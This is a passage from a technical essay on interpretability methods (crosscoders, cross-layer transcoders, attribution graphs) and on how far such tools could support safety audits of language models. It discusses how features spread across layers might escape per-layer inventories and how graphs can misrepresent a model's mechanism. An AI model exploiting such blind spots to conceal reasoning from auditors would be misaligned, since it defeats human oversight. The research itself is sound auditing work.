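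They expect a model to spread a feature across several layers when it has more layers than the computation has steps. Suppose that recognising French takes a single step, the combined output of 40 neurons. Later layers receive the same sum whether all 40 neurons are in layer 5, or 25 are in layer 5 and 15 in layer 6, so training favours neither arrangement. If these neurons also serve other features, as the superposition hypothesis holds, then in the split arrangement the features overlap across both layers.

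Experiments that rewire trained models support the idea that neighbouring layers depend on each other only loosely. In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025), researchers ran layers 17 to 27 of a 32-layer model in parallel, which reduced its depth to 23 and raised its perplexity by 3.1 points. Perplexity measures prediction error and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Shuffling layers 15 to 25 raised perplexity by 2.9 points. Running consecutive layers in parallel pairs worked well enough that the researchers also tried groups of three, which did less well.

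The layers are not fully independent, however. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) describes similar experiments on the language models Llama2-7B and BERT. Running the middle layers of Llama2-7B in parallel worked significantly better when the stream passed through the parallel group several times, and the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the group. Repetition presumably restores some of the step-by-step work that running layers in parallel removes. Mathematical and reasoning tasks also depended more on layer order than "semantic" tasks did. Layers may therefore have more scope to jointly build features that recognise what a text is about than features that result from several steps of inference. Neither study looked for a feature that neighbouring layers divide between them, so these experiments show only that layers could divide one.

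### The crosscoder's encoder, decoder and loss

Some networks have branches that really are parallel, and researchers who study them can train one dictionary on the vectors from all branches together. Lindsey and colleagues propose doing the same with layers, and call the resulting dictionary a crosscoder. Let x(1), …, x(L) be the activation vectors of one token at L layers. The encoder turns all of them into a single list of coefficients,

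c = ReLU(M(1)x(1) + M(2)x(2) + … + M(L)x(L) + b).

The decoder then rebuilds each layer from that one list, using a separate set of directions for each layer:

x̂(ℓ) = c₁d₁(ℓ) + c₂d₂(ℓ) + … + b(ℓ).

Latent 1 has one coefficient c₁ for the token and L directions, d₁(1) to d₁(L), one for each layer, any of which may be zero. A crosscoder treats a feature at layer 5 and a feature at layer 9 as the same if they are active on the same tokens, even when they point in different directions. An earlier method, which Lindsey and colleagues credit to Yun and colleagues, required the direction to be the same across layers.

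Training minimises the sum over layers of the squared errors ‖x(ℓ) − x̂(ℓ)‖², plus a sparsity penalty. For latent i the penalty is

αcᵢ(‖dᵢ(1)‖ + ‖dᵢ(2)‖ + … + ‖dᵢ(L)‖),

where α plays the same part as in an SAE and each ‖dᵢ(ℓ)‖ is the length of the latent's direction at one layer.

A crosscoder trained on block outputs can represent the jointly built feature in the table. Suppose the two layers write y₁ = a + b and y₂ = a − b. One latent computes ½y₁ + ½y₂ = a, and another computes ½y₁ − ½y₂ = b.

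But the penalty does not make the crosscoder more likely to learn them. On a message from a tester who does not want code, a = 1 and b = 0. The latent for a has coefficient 1 and a direction of length 1 at each layer, so its penalty is 2α. Two separate latents, one for each layer's output, also have a total penalty of 2α. When a and b are both 1, the penalty is 4α for the joint latents but still only 2α for the separate ones, because layer 2 writes nothing. If the penalty instead used the combined length, √(‖d(1)‖² + ‖d(2)‖²), it would be about 1.4α for the joint latent on the first message, so joint latents would have a lower penalty overall as long as a and b seldom occur together.

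Lindsey and colleagues considered both penalties and used the sum of lengths in all their experiments. This penalty makes the loss comparable with that of per-layer SAEs and suits work in which layer-specific features matter. They acknowledge that the combined length gives a better trade-off between total error and the number of active latents. With the sum of lengths, the pressure to share a latent across layers comes mainly from the limited size of the dictionary, since one shared latent frees others for different features. The choice of penalty also matters when researchers use crosscoders to compare two models. Shi and colleagues describe a follow-up report in which the sum of lengths encouraged latents that belong to only one model, while the combined length produced none. The number of features a crosscoder finds to be shared across layers therefore depends partly on the choice of penalty.

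### Acausal and causal variants

The crosscoder defined above is acausal. It uses activations from all the layers it covers to reconstruct each one, so activations from layer 15 can help reconstruct layer 3, although information in the model doesn't flow from later layers to earlier ones.

In a weakly causal crosscoder, each latent reads from one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and all later ones. To reach a given loss, the version that Lindsey and colleagues tested needed an amount of compute between what per-layer SAEs and the acausal crosscoder needed. But to match the acausal crosscoder's loss, it needed a dictionary three to four times as large.

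A strictly causal crosscoder predicts only what the model computes from the activations it reads, without reconstructing those activations. The main example is the cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Crosscoders of this kind cannot capture what attention does. Terms vary between papers, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses "causal crosscoder" for any crosscoder that predicts later layers from earlier ones.

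### Thirteen entries or three

Crosscoders also address the duplicates that appear in per-layer lists when a feature persists across layers. In a hypothetical case from the 2024 note, features 1 and 2 are present in the residual stream by layer L. The MLP blocks of layers L+2 and L+3 combine them into feature 3, which might mean "both are present", and all three features are still in the stream at layer L+4.

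Per-layer SAEs would have 13 entries for the three features, ten for features 1 and 2 across five layers and three for feature 3 at layers L+2, L+3 and L+4. In a causal diagram, most of the arrows would show only that a feature at one layer causes itself at the next. An ideal crosscoder would have three entries, with features 1 and 2 leading to feature 3.

The shorter diagram can also skip layers. If a latent that reads at layer 10 depends on a feature that first appeared at layer 1, a causal crosscoder attributes the effect directly to layer 1 instead of tracing it through a chain of copies. This makes circuits much easier to read, but Lindsey and colleagues warn that the causal steps they show probably differ from those in the underlying model. In their example, the model produces feature 3 over two layers, and some other component might act on it after the first of those layers, which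 the three-entry diagram cannot show.

### One crosscoder against 18 autoencoders

To see whether real models have such structure, Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 SAEs, one per layer. They normalised each layer's activations so that all layers counted about equally in the loss.

With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss than the per-layer SAEs, but at large compute budgets it needed about twice as much training compute to reach the same loss. Training a crosscoder with 10,000 latents on 18 layers takes as much compute per step as training 18 SAEs with 10,000 latents each, or 180,000 in total. The SAEs can therefore have many more latents for the same compute, yet the crosscoder needed only about twice the compute to match their loss, which suggests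 that a large share of the SAEs' latents duplicate one another.

For a given number of active latents, counted across all layers, the crosscoder left the least error. In principle, researchers could match this result by training SAEs and then grouping latents that are active on the same tokens. Lindsey and colleagues expect this to be difficult in practice because SAE training is partly random, so dictionaries for neighbouring layers may divide the same material differently.

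These results show that layers have a lot in common, which persistence alone could explain, so the researchers looked at how individual latents behave from layer to layer. In a random sample of 50, most had their longest decoder direction at one layer and shorter ones before and after it. The decline was sometimes abrupt but often gradual, and many latents had directions of substantial length at most or all layers. In another experiment, the researchers limited each latent to a window of consecutive layers. The loss improved fairly steadily as they widened the window from one layer to all 18, so no width stood out as the natural extent of a feature.

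A feature should grow gradually if several layers build it together. Lindsey and colleagues call such growth consistent with cross-layer superposition, but they point out that one layer could also produce a feature unambiguously and the next amplify it. They think circuit analysis would be needed to decide between the two explanations. They also ask readers to treat the whole note like results presented at a lab meeting.

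The directions of the latents also changed. They were much more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict but still drifted substantially, even across layers where their length stayed large. One latent persisted through the entire model while its direction changed rapidly. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the residual stream does not just carry these features along passively. Barez and colleagues instead cite the same work as a sign that the model represents certain features consistently across layers rather than recomputing them. Both descriptions could be right, even for the same latent, because a further experiment in the note suggests how a feature can keep its meaning while its direction changes.

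In that experiment, the latents read the residual stream just before an MLP block and were used to reconstruct both that stream and the block's output. They fell into three clear groups: those found only in the stream, those found only in the output, and those found in both. Latents found only in the output are features that the block newly computed. One of these was active on words that mark something as unique, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were latents for the individual words. Latents found in both places had only weakly related directions in the stream and the output. The researchers infer that MLP blocks pass on many features without any nonlinear change, but along a new direction.

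When a feature is passed on in this way, its direction drifts even though a single layer computed it, so drift is no better evidence than gradual growth that several layers built the feature jointly. Drift still matters when using a per-layer list of features. Matching features across layers by comparing their directions will miss many copies, and removing a feature's layer 5 direction from the residual stream at layer 9 may leave most of the feature in place.

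### How many layers a latent depends on

The length of a decoder direction tells us where a latent helps with reconstruction but not which layers make it active. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measure the two separately. For a given latent, let N(ℓ) be the length of its decoder direction at layer ℓ. Its norm coherence is

(N(1) + N(2) + … + N(L)) / (the largest N(ℓ)).

The result is 1 if the latent writes to a single layer and L if it writes equally to all layers. Functional coherence has the same form but replaces N(ℓ) with S(ℓ), the average relative change in the latent's activity when the researchers set layer ℓ's input to the crosscoder to zero and leave the other inputs unchanged. For example, if a latent in an eight-layer crosscoder loses 80 per cent of its activity when layer 3 is zeroed and 10 per cent when any one of the other seven is zeroed, its functional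 coherence is (0.8 + 7 × 0.1) / 0.8, or about 1.9. If it lost one eighth of its activity whichever layer was zeroed, the score would be 8.

Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on the residual stream at eight middle layers of four small language models: GPT2-Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma2-2B. On Pythia-410M, the typical latent wrote to nearly all the layers (average norm coherence was above 7 out of a possible 8) but took its value from one or two (average functional coherence was about 2). Earlier researchers had looked only at decoder norms, which don't show this difference.

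Demou and colleagues blame two aspects of the standard design. First, each layer has its own encoder and decoder matrices, and nothing links a latent's weights at one layer to its weights at another. Second, the loss does not penalise a latent for relying on a single layer. Their alternative, the factorized masked crosscoder (fmxcoder), changes both.

The first change is tensor factorisation. The encoder has one weight for each combination of a coordinate j of the activation vector, a latent i and a layer ℓ. Instead of learning each weight freely, an fmxcoder computes it from three smaller matrices,

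E(j, i, ℓ) = trace(AⱼBᵢCₗ),

where the trace is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. All latents share the matrix Cₗ for a given layer, and a latent uses the same matrix Bᵢ at every layer. A training step that improves a latent at one layer therefore also changes its weights at the others. The decoder has the same structure. The researchers chose the matrix sizes so that an fmxcoder has about as many parameters as a standard crosscoder.

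The second change is layer masking. For each training token, the researchers set each layer's input to zero with 5 per cent probability, independently of the other layers, and still require the fmxcoder to reconstruct all eight layers. About a third of the tokens are then missing at least one layer. A latent that reads only one layer fails whenever that layer is missing, while a latent that reads several can still give roughly the right value.

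Neither change raised functional coherence on Pythia-410M when the researchers applied it alone. Together they doubled it, to about 4.

### Results on Gemma2-2B

Demou and colleagues tested the dictionaries on six text classification tasks, such as identifying a person's occupation from a short biography or the sentiment of a product review. For each task, they chose the single latent that best separated the classes and measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on new text. They also had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model, score how much the tokens that most strongly activated each latent shared a meaning, and how much they shared only a surface form, such as being digits or closing brackets. A latent counted as semantic if it scored above 0.7 for meaning and below 0.3 for form.

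| Gemma2-2B | SAE | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder without masking | fmxcoder with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probing F1 | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |
| Share of variance explained | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Latents judged semantic | not reported | 405 | not reported | 3,319 |
| Latents judged surface-level | not reported | 6,624 | not reported | 4,153 |

Semantic latents rose from 405 to 3,319, or from about 2 per cent of the dictionary to about 20 per cent. More than half of the latents in each dictionary fell into neither class.

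The two studies compared different things, which may explain why the standard crosscoder's poor results seem to contradict the 2024 note. Lindsey and colleagues held the total number of latents across all layers constant. Demou and colleagues trained the SAEs and the crosscoders with the same hyperparameters. If that included the 16,384 latents and the average of 64 active latents per token, the crosscoder had to describe eight layers with the same number of total and active latents that each SAE had for one.

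A list meant to support a safety claim needs good coverage, and the crosscoder did badly here, leaving 22 per cent of the variance unexplained, against 13 per cent for the SAE. The fmxcoders recovered most of the difference, but on Gemma2-2B their squared error was still higher than the SAE's (2.03 without masking, against 1.58).

The probing results also don't suggest that depending on more layers makes latents more useful. F1 was highest without masking, and on Pythia-410M the fmxcoder without masking had the same low functional coherence as the standard crosscoder. When the researchers raised the masking probability on that model from 0 to 10 per cent, functional coherence roughly doubled and F1 fell by up to 14 points. The gain in F1 must therefore come from the factorisation. The factorisation, the masking or both could have contributed to the count of semantic latents, since Demou and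 colleagues compare the standard crosscoder only with the version that has both.

All these results come from models of at most about 2 billion parameters, with eight layers taken from the middle of each and one training run per configuration. Demou and colleagues caution that a cheap judge such as GPT-4o-mini does not always reliably distinguish shared meaning from shared grammatical role.

### Depending on many layers without being built by them

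Demou and colleagues use functional coherence to assess whether a latent represents a multi-layer feature. This is reasonable for a feature that persists across several layers. The score is much weaker evidence of cross-layer superposition, because they measured it on the residual stream, which at later layers still contains what earlier layers wrote.

A persistent feature that one layer computed before the first of the eight is present in all eight activation vectors, and the encoder can read it from any one of them or average over all. The reconstruction may be equally good either way, but functional coherence is 1 in the first case and 8 in the second, even though the model did the same thing in both. Layer masking favors averaging, because a latent that averages over eight copies loses little when one is missing. A higher score after masking may therefore mean only that the dictionary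 now reads more of the available copies.

The low scores are just as hard to interpret. In Gemma2-2B, an fmxcoder latent for digits had a functional coherence of 1.0 and a norm coherence of 5.8. A token's embedding already shows whether it is a digit, so the stream probably carries this information through all eight layers and the encoder happens to read it from one. Reading from one layer isn't always a defect, either. Every latent of a weakly causal crosscoder does so by design and has a functional coherence of exactly 1, and Lindsey and colleagues found this variant helpful for simplifying circuits.

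A jointly built feature can have a low score too. In the table at the start of this section, the stream after layer 2 contains 2a, so an encoder can recover a from that layer alone, although two layers had to contribute.

Block outputs would give a better test, because a passively carried feature is present only in the output of the layer that computed it, whereas a latent for the jointly built feature needs the outputs of both layers. Amplification could still produce a high score, so the researcher would also have to check whether either output alone is enough. Layer masking would be the wrong training method for this search, because it favours features that survive the loss of a layer, and a jointly built feature becomes ambiguous when one of its parts is missing. Demou and colleagues list MLP and attention outputs among the cases they have not tested.

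Even a good result on block outputs would mainly describe the dictionary, and only secondarily the model. Showing that the model uses the joint feature would require removing one layer's contribution in the model itself and finding that later layers then confuse a with b, which neither study did. In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues review the evidence from the 2024 note and consider it unresolved whether cross-layer latents reflect a representation that layers share or repeated appearances of a feature that one layer produced.

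### The missing capacity bound

A theoretical limit on the number of features that several layers can store together might help settle how much a model could hide in this way. Such limits exist for a single layer. Suppose that at most k of d features are active at once. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a width of roughly k² to read back every possible combination, while decoders based on sparse optimisation can do so, under suitable conditions, with a width proportional to k log(d/k). For 50 active features out of a million, ignoring constant factors, this gives about 2,500 dimensions for the linear map and about 500 for sparse optimisation.

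Shi and colleagues found no such bound for features spread across layers, and adding up the widths of the layers does not supply one. A model with 40 layers and a stream of 5,000 numbers has 200,000 numbers per token, but if every layer just copied the stream, the last 195,000 would add nothing. Real layers do more than copy, but what they add depends on what they receive, so a bound has to account for the dependence between layers.

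It also has to specify whether a researcher or a later layer of the model is reading the features. A researcher with a crosscoder has access to all 40 layers at once, but layer 30 has access only to the stream that reaches it, in which the contributions of the earlier layers are already added together. The researcher may therefore be able to recover more features than layer 30 can. A feature that no single layer can read could still matter for safety, because layer 10 could act on one fragment of it and layer 20 on another, and the two effects could combine in the output even though the model never assembled the feature in one place.

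Katta starts from scaling laws and considers two models that should have the same capacity to represent features, although one has half as many neurons. For cross-layer superposition to make up the difference, he argues, the number of features it stores must grow faster than linearly. The argument is informal and does not show that any network can meet this requirement.

The question could also matter less than it seems. Shi and colleagues note that if crosscoder latents are mostly features that one layer produced and others amplified, the existing single-layer results may already describe the relevant limits. Until someone settles this, there is no known upper limit on how many jointly built features an inventory based on per-layer lists could be missing.

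## Describing what happens between layers: transcoders, attribution graphs and attention

SAEs can show that latents for "Texas" and "capital city" are active at layer 10 and that a latent for "Austin" is active at layer 12. They don't show that the first two produced the third. Layer 11 may have computed "Austin" from something else, or an attention block may have copied it from an earlier sentence. An acausal crosscoder gives a shorter list of features, but it doesn't show which features produced which either. Supporting a claim such as "no deception feature takes part in circuit X" requires knowing how the features are connected as well as which ones are active.

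The weights of the MLP block don't give these connections directly, because the block is nonlinear. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(p + q − 1), where p and q are the values of two latents. Raising p from 0 to 1 has no effect if q is 0, but changes the neuron's output from 0 to 1 if q is 1. No single number therefore describes how strongly p affects later computation.

Researchers can instead intervene on one latent at a time and measure the effect on the output. Shi and colleagues describe a study of subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M in which circuits of about 100 SAE latents explained most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. But the circuits the researchers then interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of 0.21, where 1 means the circuit alone fully reproduces the behaviour.

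### Transcoders

A transcoder avoids the problem by imitating the block. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train a sparse dictionary that takes the MLP block's input x and predicts its output y:

c = ReLU(Mx + b), ŷ = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃ + …

A transcoder's formulas are almost the same as an SAE's, but training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖² plus a sparsity penalty, whereas an SAE has x in place of y. Each latent is a rule of the form "when the input contains this, add that to the output".

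The nonlinearity is now inside the latent, so the connection between any two latents in different layers is a fixed number. Suppose an earlier latent writes along d = (1, 0) and a later one reads along m = (0.6, 0.8). The inner product of d and m is 0.6, so when the earlier latent has the value 2, it contributes 1.2 to the later latent's input through the residual stream, whatever else is active (leaving normalisation aside). Dunefsky and colleagues wanted this property so they could study how a circuit behaves in general, not only on one input.

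The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets each latent write to later layers too. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a methods paper from Anthropic, compute the latents of layer ℓ from the residual stream x(ℓ) just before its MLP block:

c(ℓ) = JumpReLU(M(ℓ)x(ℓ)).

JumpReLU passes a value on unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise gives zero. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up contributions from the latents of that layer and all earlier ones:

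ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)c(1) + D(2→ℓ)c(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)c(ℓ).

The matrix D(2→5), for example, holds the vectors that layer 2's latents write into the MLP output of layer 5. Training minimises the squared error summed over layers, plus a penalty for each active latent. The penalty grows with the product of the latent's value and the combined length of all the vectors it writes, but eventually levels off.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial Anthropic model. They estimate that training a CLT with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B, Google's open model, would take about 3,844 hours on one H100 processor. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released an open-source library for training CLTs.

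### From a transcoder to an attribution graph

Researchers build a replacement model by replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder's latents and keeping the original attention blocks. To explain why the original model produced a particular token on a particular prompt, they adapt the replacement model to that prompt and draw a graph of the adapted model's computation.

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, attention weights and normalisation factors.
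2. They replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder's latents.
3. At every layer and token position, they add back the part of the MLP output that the latents failed to reproduce. Each of these corrections becomes an error node in the graph.
4. They freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at the recorded values.
5. They compute the direct effect of each embedding, active latent and error node on every later latent and on the output token. These effects are the edges.
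6. They prune the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

After the fourth step, the adapted model by construction gives exactly the original's output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same method, notes that this holds only for the given input because the corrections are specific to that input. Everything between latents is now linear, so a latent's value before the threshold is the sum of the edges into it. If those edges carry 1.2, 0.5 and −0.3, the value is 1.4.

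The attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues' default pruning settings remove about nine in ten nodes and lower the share of the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers group latents with similar roles by hand and label each group.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

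One published graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at 95 for the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Early latents represent each number in several ways, including its last digit and its rough size, and several paths then run in parallel.

On one path, latents for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a latent for that combination of digits, which activates "the sum ends in 5". On the others, latents for rough size, such as "about 30" and "about 59", activate a latent for sums near 92. Together, the paths activate a latent for sums ending in 95, which raises the probability of the token 95. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two imprecise results together give the exact answer.

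The latents for combinations of digits are necessary because a single latent cannot recognise a sum directly from its parts. Before the threshold is applied, a latent's value is the sum of separate contributions from each number, so its values on 1+4 and 2+3 must add up to the same total as its values on 1+3 and 2+4. If a latent is active on both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, so it cannot mean "the sum is 5".

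To check the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" latents in the original model, which suppressed the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. They warn against reading too much into this, because suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, when by the same logic it should have given 92.

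A per-layer list could include every one of these latents without showing that separate calculations run in parallel and combine at the end. Its labels could also be wrong. Working only from example passages, the researchers had mistaken a latent for the step "6 plus 9" for one representing its result, "the sum ends in 5". They could correct this because they could plot each latent over all 10,000 additions of numbers below 100, but no such plot is possible for refusal or deception.

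### How much of the model a graph covers

Without the corrections, the replacement model matches the original much less closely. When Ameisen and colleagues put their largest CLT into the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of prompts. The test was demanding because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on its own set of prompts, so the two figures are not comparable.

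Small errors accumulate when transcoders replace every layer. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), an image classifier stayed close to its normal accuracy with transcoders replacing only the late layers, but performed worse with all layers replaced at all positions. The pattern was similar for cross-layer and per-layer transcoders. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes the same risk in an image generator, where errors can compound over 16 layers and four rounds of refinement, though the generated images remained qualitatively the same.

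Ameisen and colleagues measure an attribution graph's replacement score, the share of influence on the output that runs from the prompt through latents alone. Suppose 60 per cent of the influence on the output comes from latent P, 30 per cent from latent Q and 10 per cent from an error node. If half of P's input comes from the prompt and half from errors, and all of Q's comes from the prompt, the score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.6. The completeness score is the average, over nodes, of the share of each node's direct input that does not come from errors, so a node with some input from errors still counts in part.

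On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the CLT graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. With per-layer transcoders, the scores were 0.37 and 0.78. The CLT graph's replacement score means that 39 per cent of the influence still came from uninterpretable nodes.

Coverage can be far worse on unusual inputs, including the kind of prompt safety inspectors would care about. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for software to steal passwords. But almost all the graph's nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

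A transcoder, like any dictionary, may imitate the model through a mechanism the model doesn't use, even when a graph has few errors. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this point about a published graph in which a "Texas" latent becomes active before the model answers "Austin".

Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing latents and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. Across 20 prompts, the predicted and measured influence of one latent on another had a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the adapted replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

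Some of the agreement between attribution graphs and experiments is built into the method. With attention frozen, an experiment is nearly certain to confirm a direct edge, because it repeats the linear calculation that produced the edge. Testing whether suppressing one latent weakens a second, and thereby a third, is more informative. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues typically found the effects they expected, but they changed whole groups of latents at once and reported results for the choice of layers that gave the largest effect.

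### Seven copies of Copenhagen

Cross-layer latents shorten the paths in attribution graphs. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the 18-layer model answers "Denmark". The graph made with per-layer transcoders contains a seven-step path in which each step is a latent for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) represents that whole chain with latents at layer 1. For a capital-city analogy of this kind, the average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT.

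The repeated latents have a function in the model. In many language models, the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer. Each block normalises its input, so anything written early becomes relatively fainter unless later layers strengthen it. If a model uses "Copenhagen" at layer 15, it may have to amplify it many times before then. If a per-layer dictionary lacks the latent for one of these steps, the researcher can't trace the chain through that step. This gap cannot occur when one latent covers the whole chain.

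In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and the two kinds then strengthen each other over several layers. The shorter CLT graph does not show this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the exchange also happens in the model, the CLT is unfaithful to the model's mechanism.

### Better scores in 2026

Newer training methods have reduced the error. A TopK dictionary keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents and sets the rest to zero. The simplest version for a CLT keeps ten in each of the model's 36 layers, even though some layers are harder to reconstruct than others. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pools the latents of all layers and keeps the 360 strongest, so the harder layers can use more of them.

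The researchers trained CLTs of several designs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and scored attribution graphs for 100 prompts.

| | JumpReLU | Ten per layer | Cross-Layer TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active latents per token | 452 | 360 | 360 |
| Variance unexplained | 32.2% | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Dead latents | 41.2% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Replacement score | 0.589 | 0.577 | 0.617 |
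| Completeness score | 0.897 | 0.894 | 0.902 |

Cross-Layer TopK does best on both scores, though 38 per cent of the influence still comes from errors. More active latents can also raise the replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues give this as the reason JumpReLU, which has more of them, scores higher than the ten-per-layer design despite reconstructing the model worst.

Zhuo and colleagues also find that unexplained variance falls with dictionary size m in proportion to m^−0.16. Doubling the dictionary therefore lowers it by about 11 per cent. If the trend continued, halving it through size alone would take a dictionary about 76 times as large. They measured the trend only over a fourfold range, but it gives no reason to expect a nearly complete account soon.

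Neither score measures whether the latents respond as the original block does when its input changes slightly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tests this for six per-layer transcoders trained on Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. It compares Jacobians, tables of how fast each output changes with each input. In late layers, the transcoders' Jacobians matched the original block's less closely than those of a small selection of the block's own neurons, by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Nearly all of the transcoders' agreement in those layers came from latents that correspond to single neurons. By contrast, Ameisen and colleagues found both kinds of transcoder clearly better than thresholded neurons on measures of interpretability and graph completeness. A dictionary can evidently be easier to interpret than the neurons without matching the block's computation more closely.

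### A two-step circuit shown as one step

The 2024 note on crosscoders warned that its simplified causal diagrams probably differ from what the model does. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, make the fullest case that this mismatch is a systematic problem. They had noticed that findings that looked solid with per-layer transcoders often failed to reappear with cross-layer transcoders.

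Their main demonstration uses a network whose weights they set by hand. It has two MLP layers and four inputs, a to d, each either 1 or −1, and it computes whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. Four neurons in the first layer detect the differences:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

A single neuron in the second layer combines them:

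i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

If a = 1 and b = −1, then e = 1. If c and d also differ, g or h is 1, and i = 1. If only one pair differs, i = 0. The second layer uses only the results of the first, so this is a two-step computation.

With enough pressure towards sparsity, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer latents. Four of its first-layer latents each activated on one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. The CLT had in effect learned a lookup table, whereas a per-layer transcoder trained on the same network learned a second step that takes e, f, g and h as input.

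The penalty encourages such shortcuts. As in a crosscoder, it applies to the combined length of a latent's directions, so one latent that writes to four layers gets a smaller penalty than four separate latents (2 instead of 4, if every direction has length 1). The reduction is the same for a latent that skips steps. The penalty also levels off, so it increases little when a strongly active latent writes to more layers.

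Lange and colleagues found the expected signs in GPT-2 small, where their CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones. Per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers across layers. Zhuo and colleagues report something similar in a much larger model. Cross-Layer TopK activates an average of 13.8 latents in layer 3, although early layers are easy to reconstruct, and 0.9 in the last layer. Early latents help reconstruct the last layers' outputs. The same uneven distribution would appear if the model really did compute many features early and keep amplifying them, so it is a warning sign but not proof.

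The per-layer and CLT graphs differ on how Gemma 2 2B completes a phrase from the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". The per-layer graph suggests general grammar with a little memorisation, while the CLT graph suggests pure memorisation. The per-layer graph includes latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing these latents changed the prediction for the real licence to "selling" and shifted the predictions for an invented licence towards participles such as "publishing" and "printing". Lange and colleagues could find no counterpart to these latents in the CLT graph, where "sell" depends mainly on latents in the first two layers.

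Nobody knows which description is right, and Lange and colleagues concede that the model may use a lookup table and that the intermediate steps may be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. The two dictionaries also came from different teams, so other differences in training could explain some of the contrast. In the abstract of the conference version, listed for ICML 2026, Lange and colleagues still describe their evidence from real language models as preliminary. The toy network has only 16 possible inputs, and a lookup table may be impractical for the vast range of inputs a language model receives.

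In the comments, one reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than 1 and −1. Lange and colleagues liked the test but disagreed with the definition, since two different procedures for multiplication can give the same answer on every input. The reader's definition still covers much of what matters for safety, because a wrong account of the mechanism does most harm when it leads people to expect good behaviour in a situation nobody has tested. Another reader thought the licence case might show only that one CLT had missed one feature. Lange and colleagues replied that the training objective favours such omissions, and said they were working on more cases.

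They thought the most promising remedy was to penalize the sum of the lengths at each layer, which removes the discount. A third commenter had already tried this on Qwen 3 models and saw little difference in how active latents were distributed across layers. Another option is to limit each latent to the next five layers or so, which would rule out the longest jumps and reduce the compute needed for training.

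Lange and colleagues also describe an experiment that separates jointly built features from multi-step circuits by stopping the later layer from reading what the earlier one wrote and checking whether the result survives. It survives in the earlier example, where one layer writes a + b and the next a − b, because the second layer never used the first layer's output, but it does not survive in the toy network. A CLT may represent either case with one early latent, although only the toy network has an intermediate step that this would hide. In the case of the payments kept below a reporting threshold, the revealing step is the comparison of the running total with 10,000, which would be hidden by a latent that led directly from the ledger to "postpone".

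### Why the model attended to that token

An attribution graph traces the information that attention moves between positions, but it takes the attention weights as given. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this makes their graphs "essentially useless".

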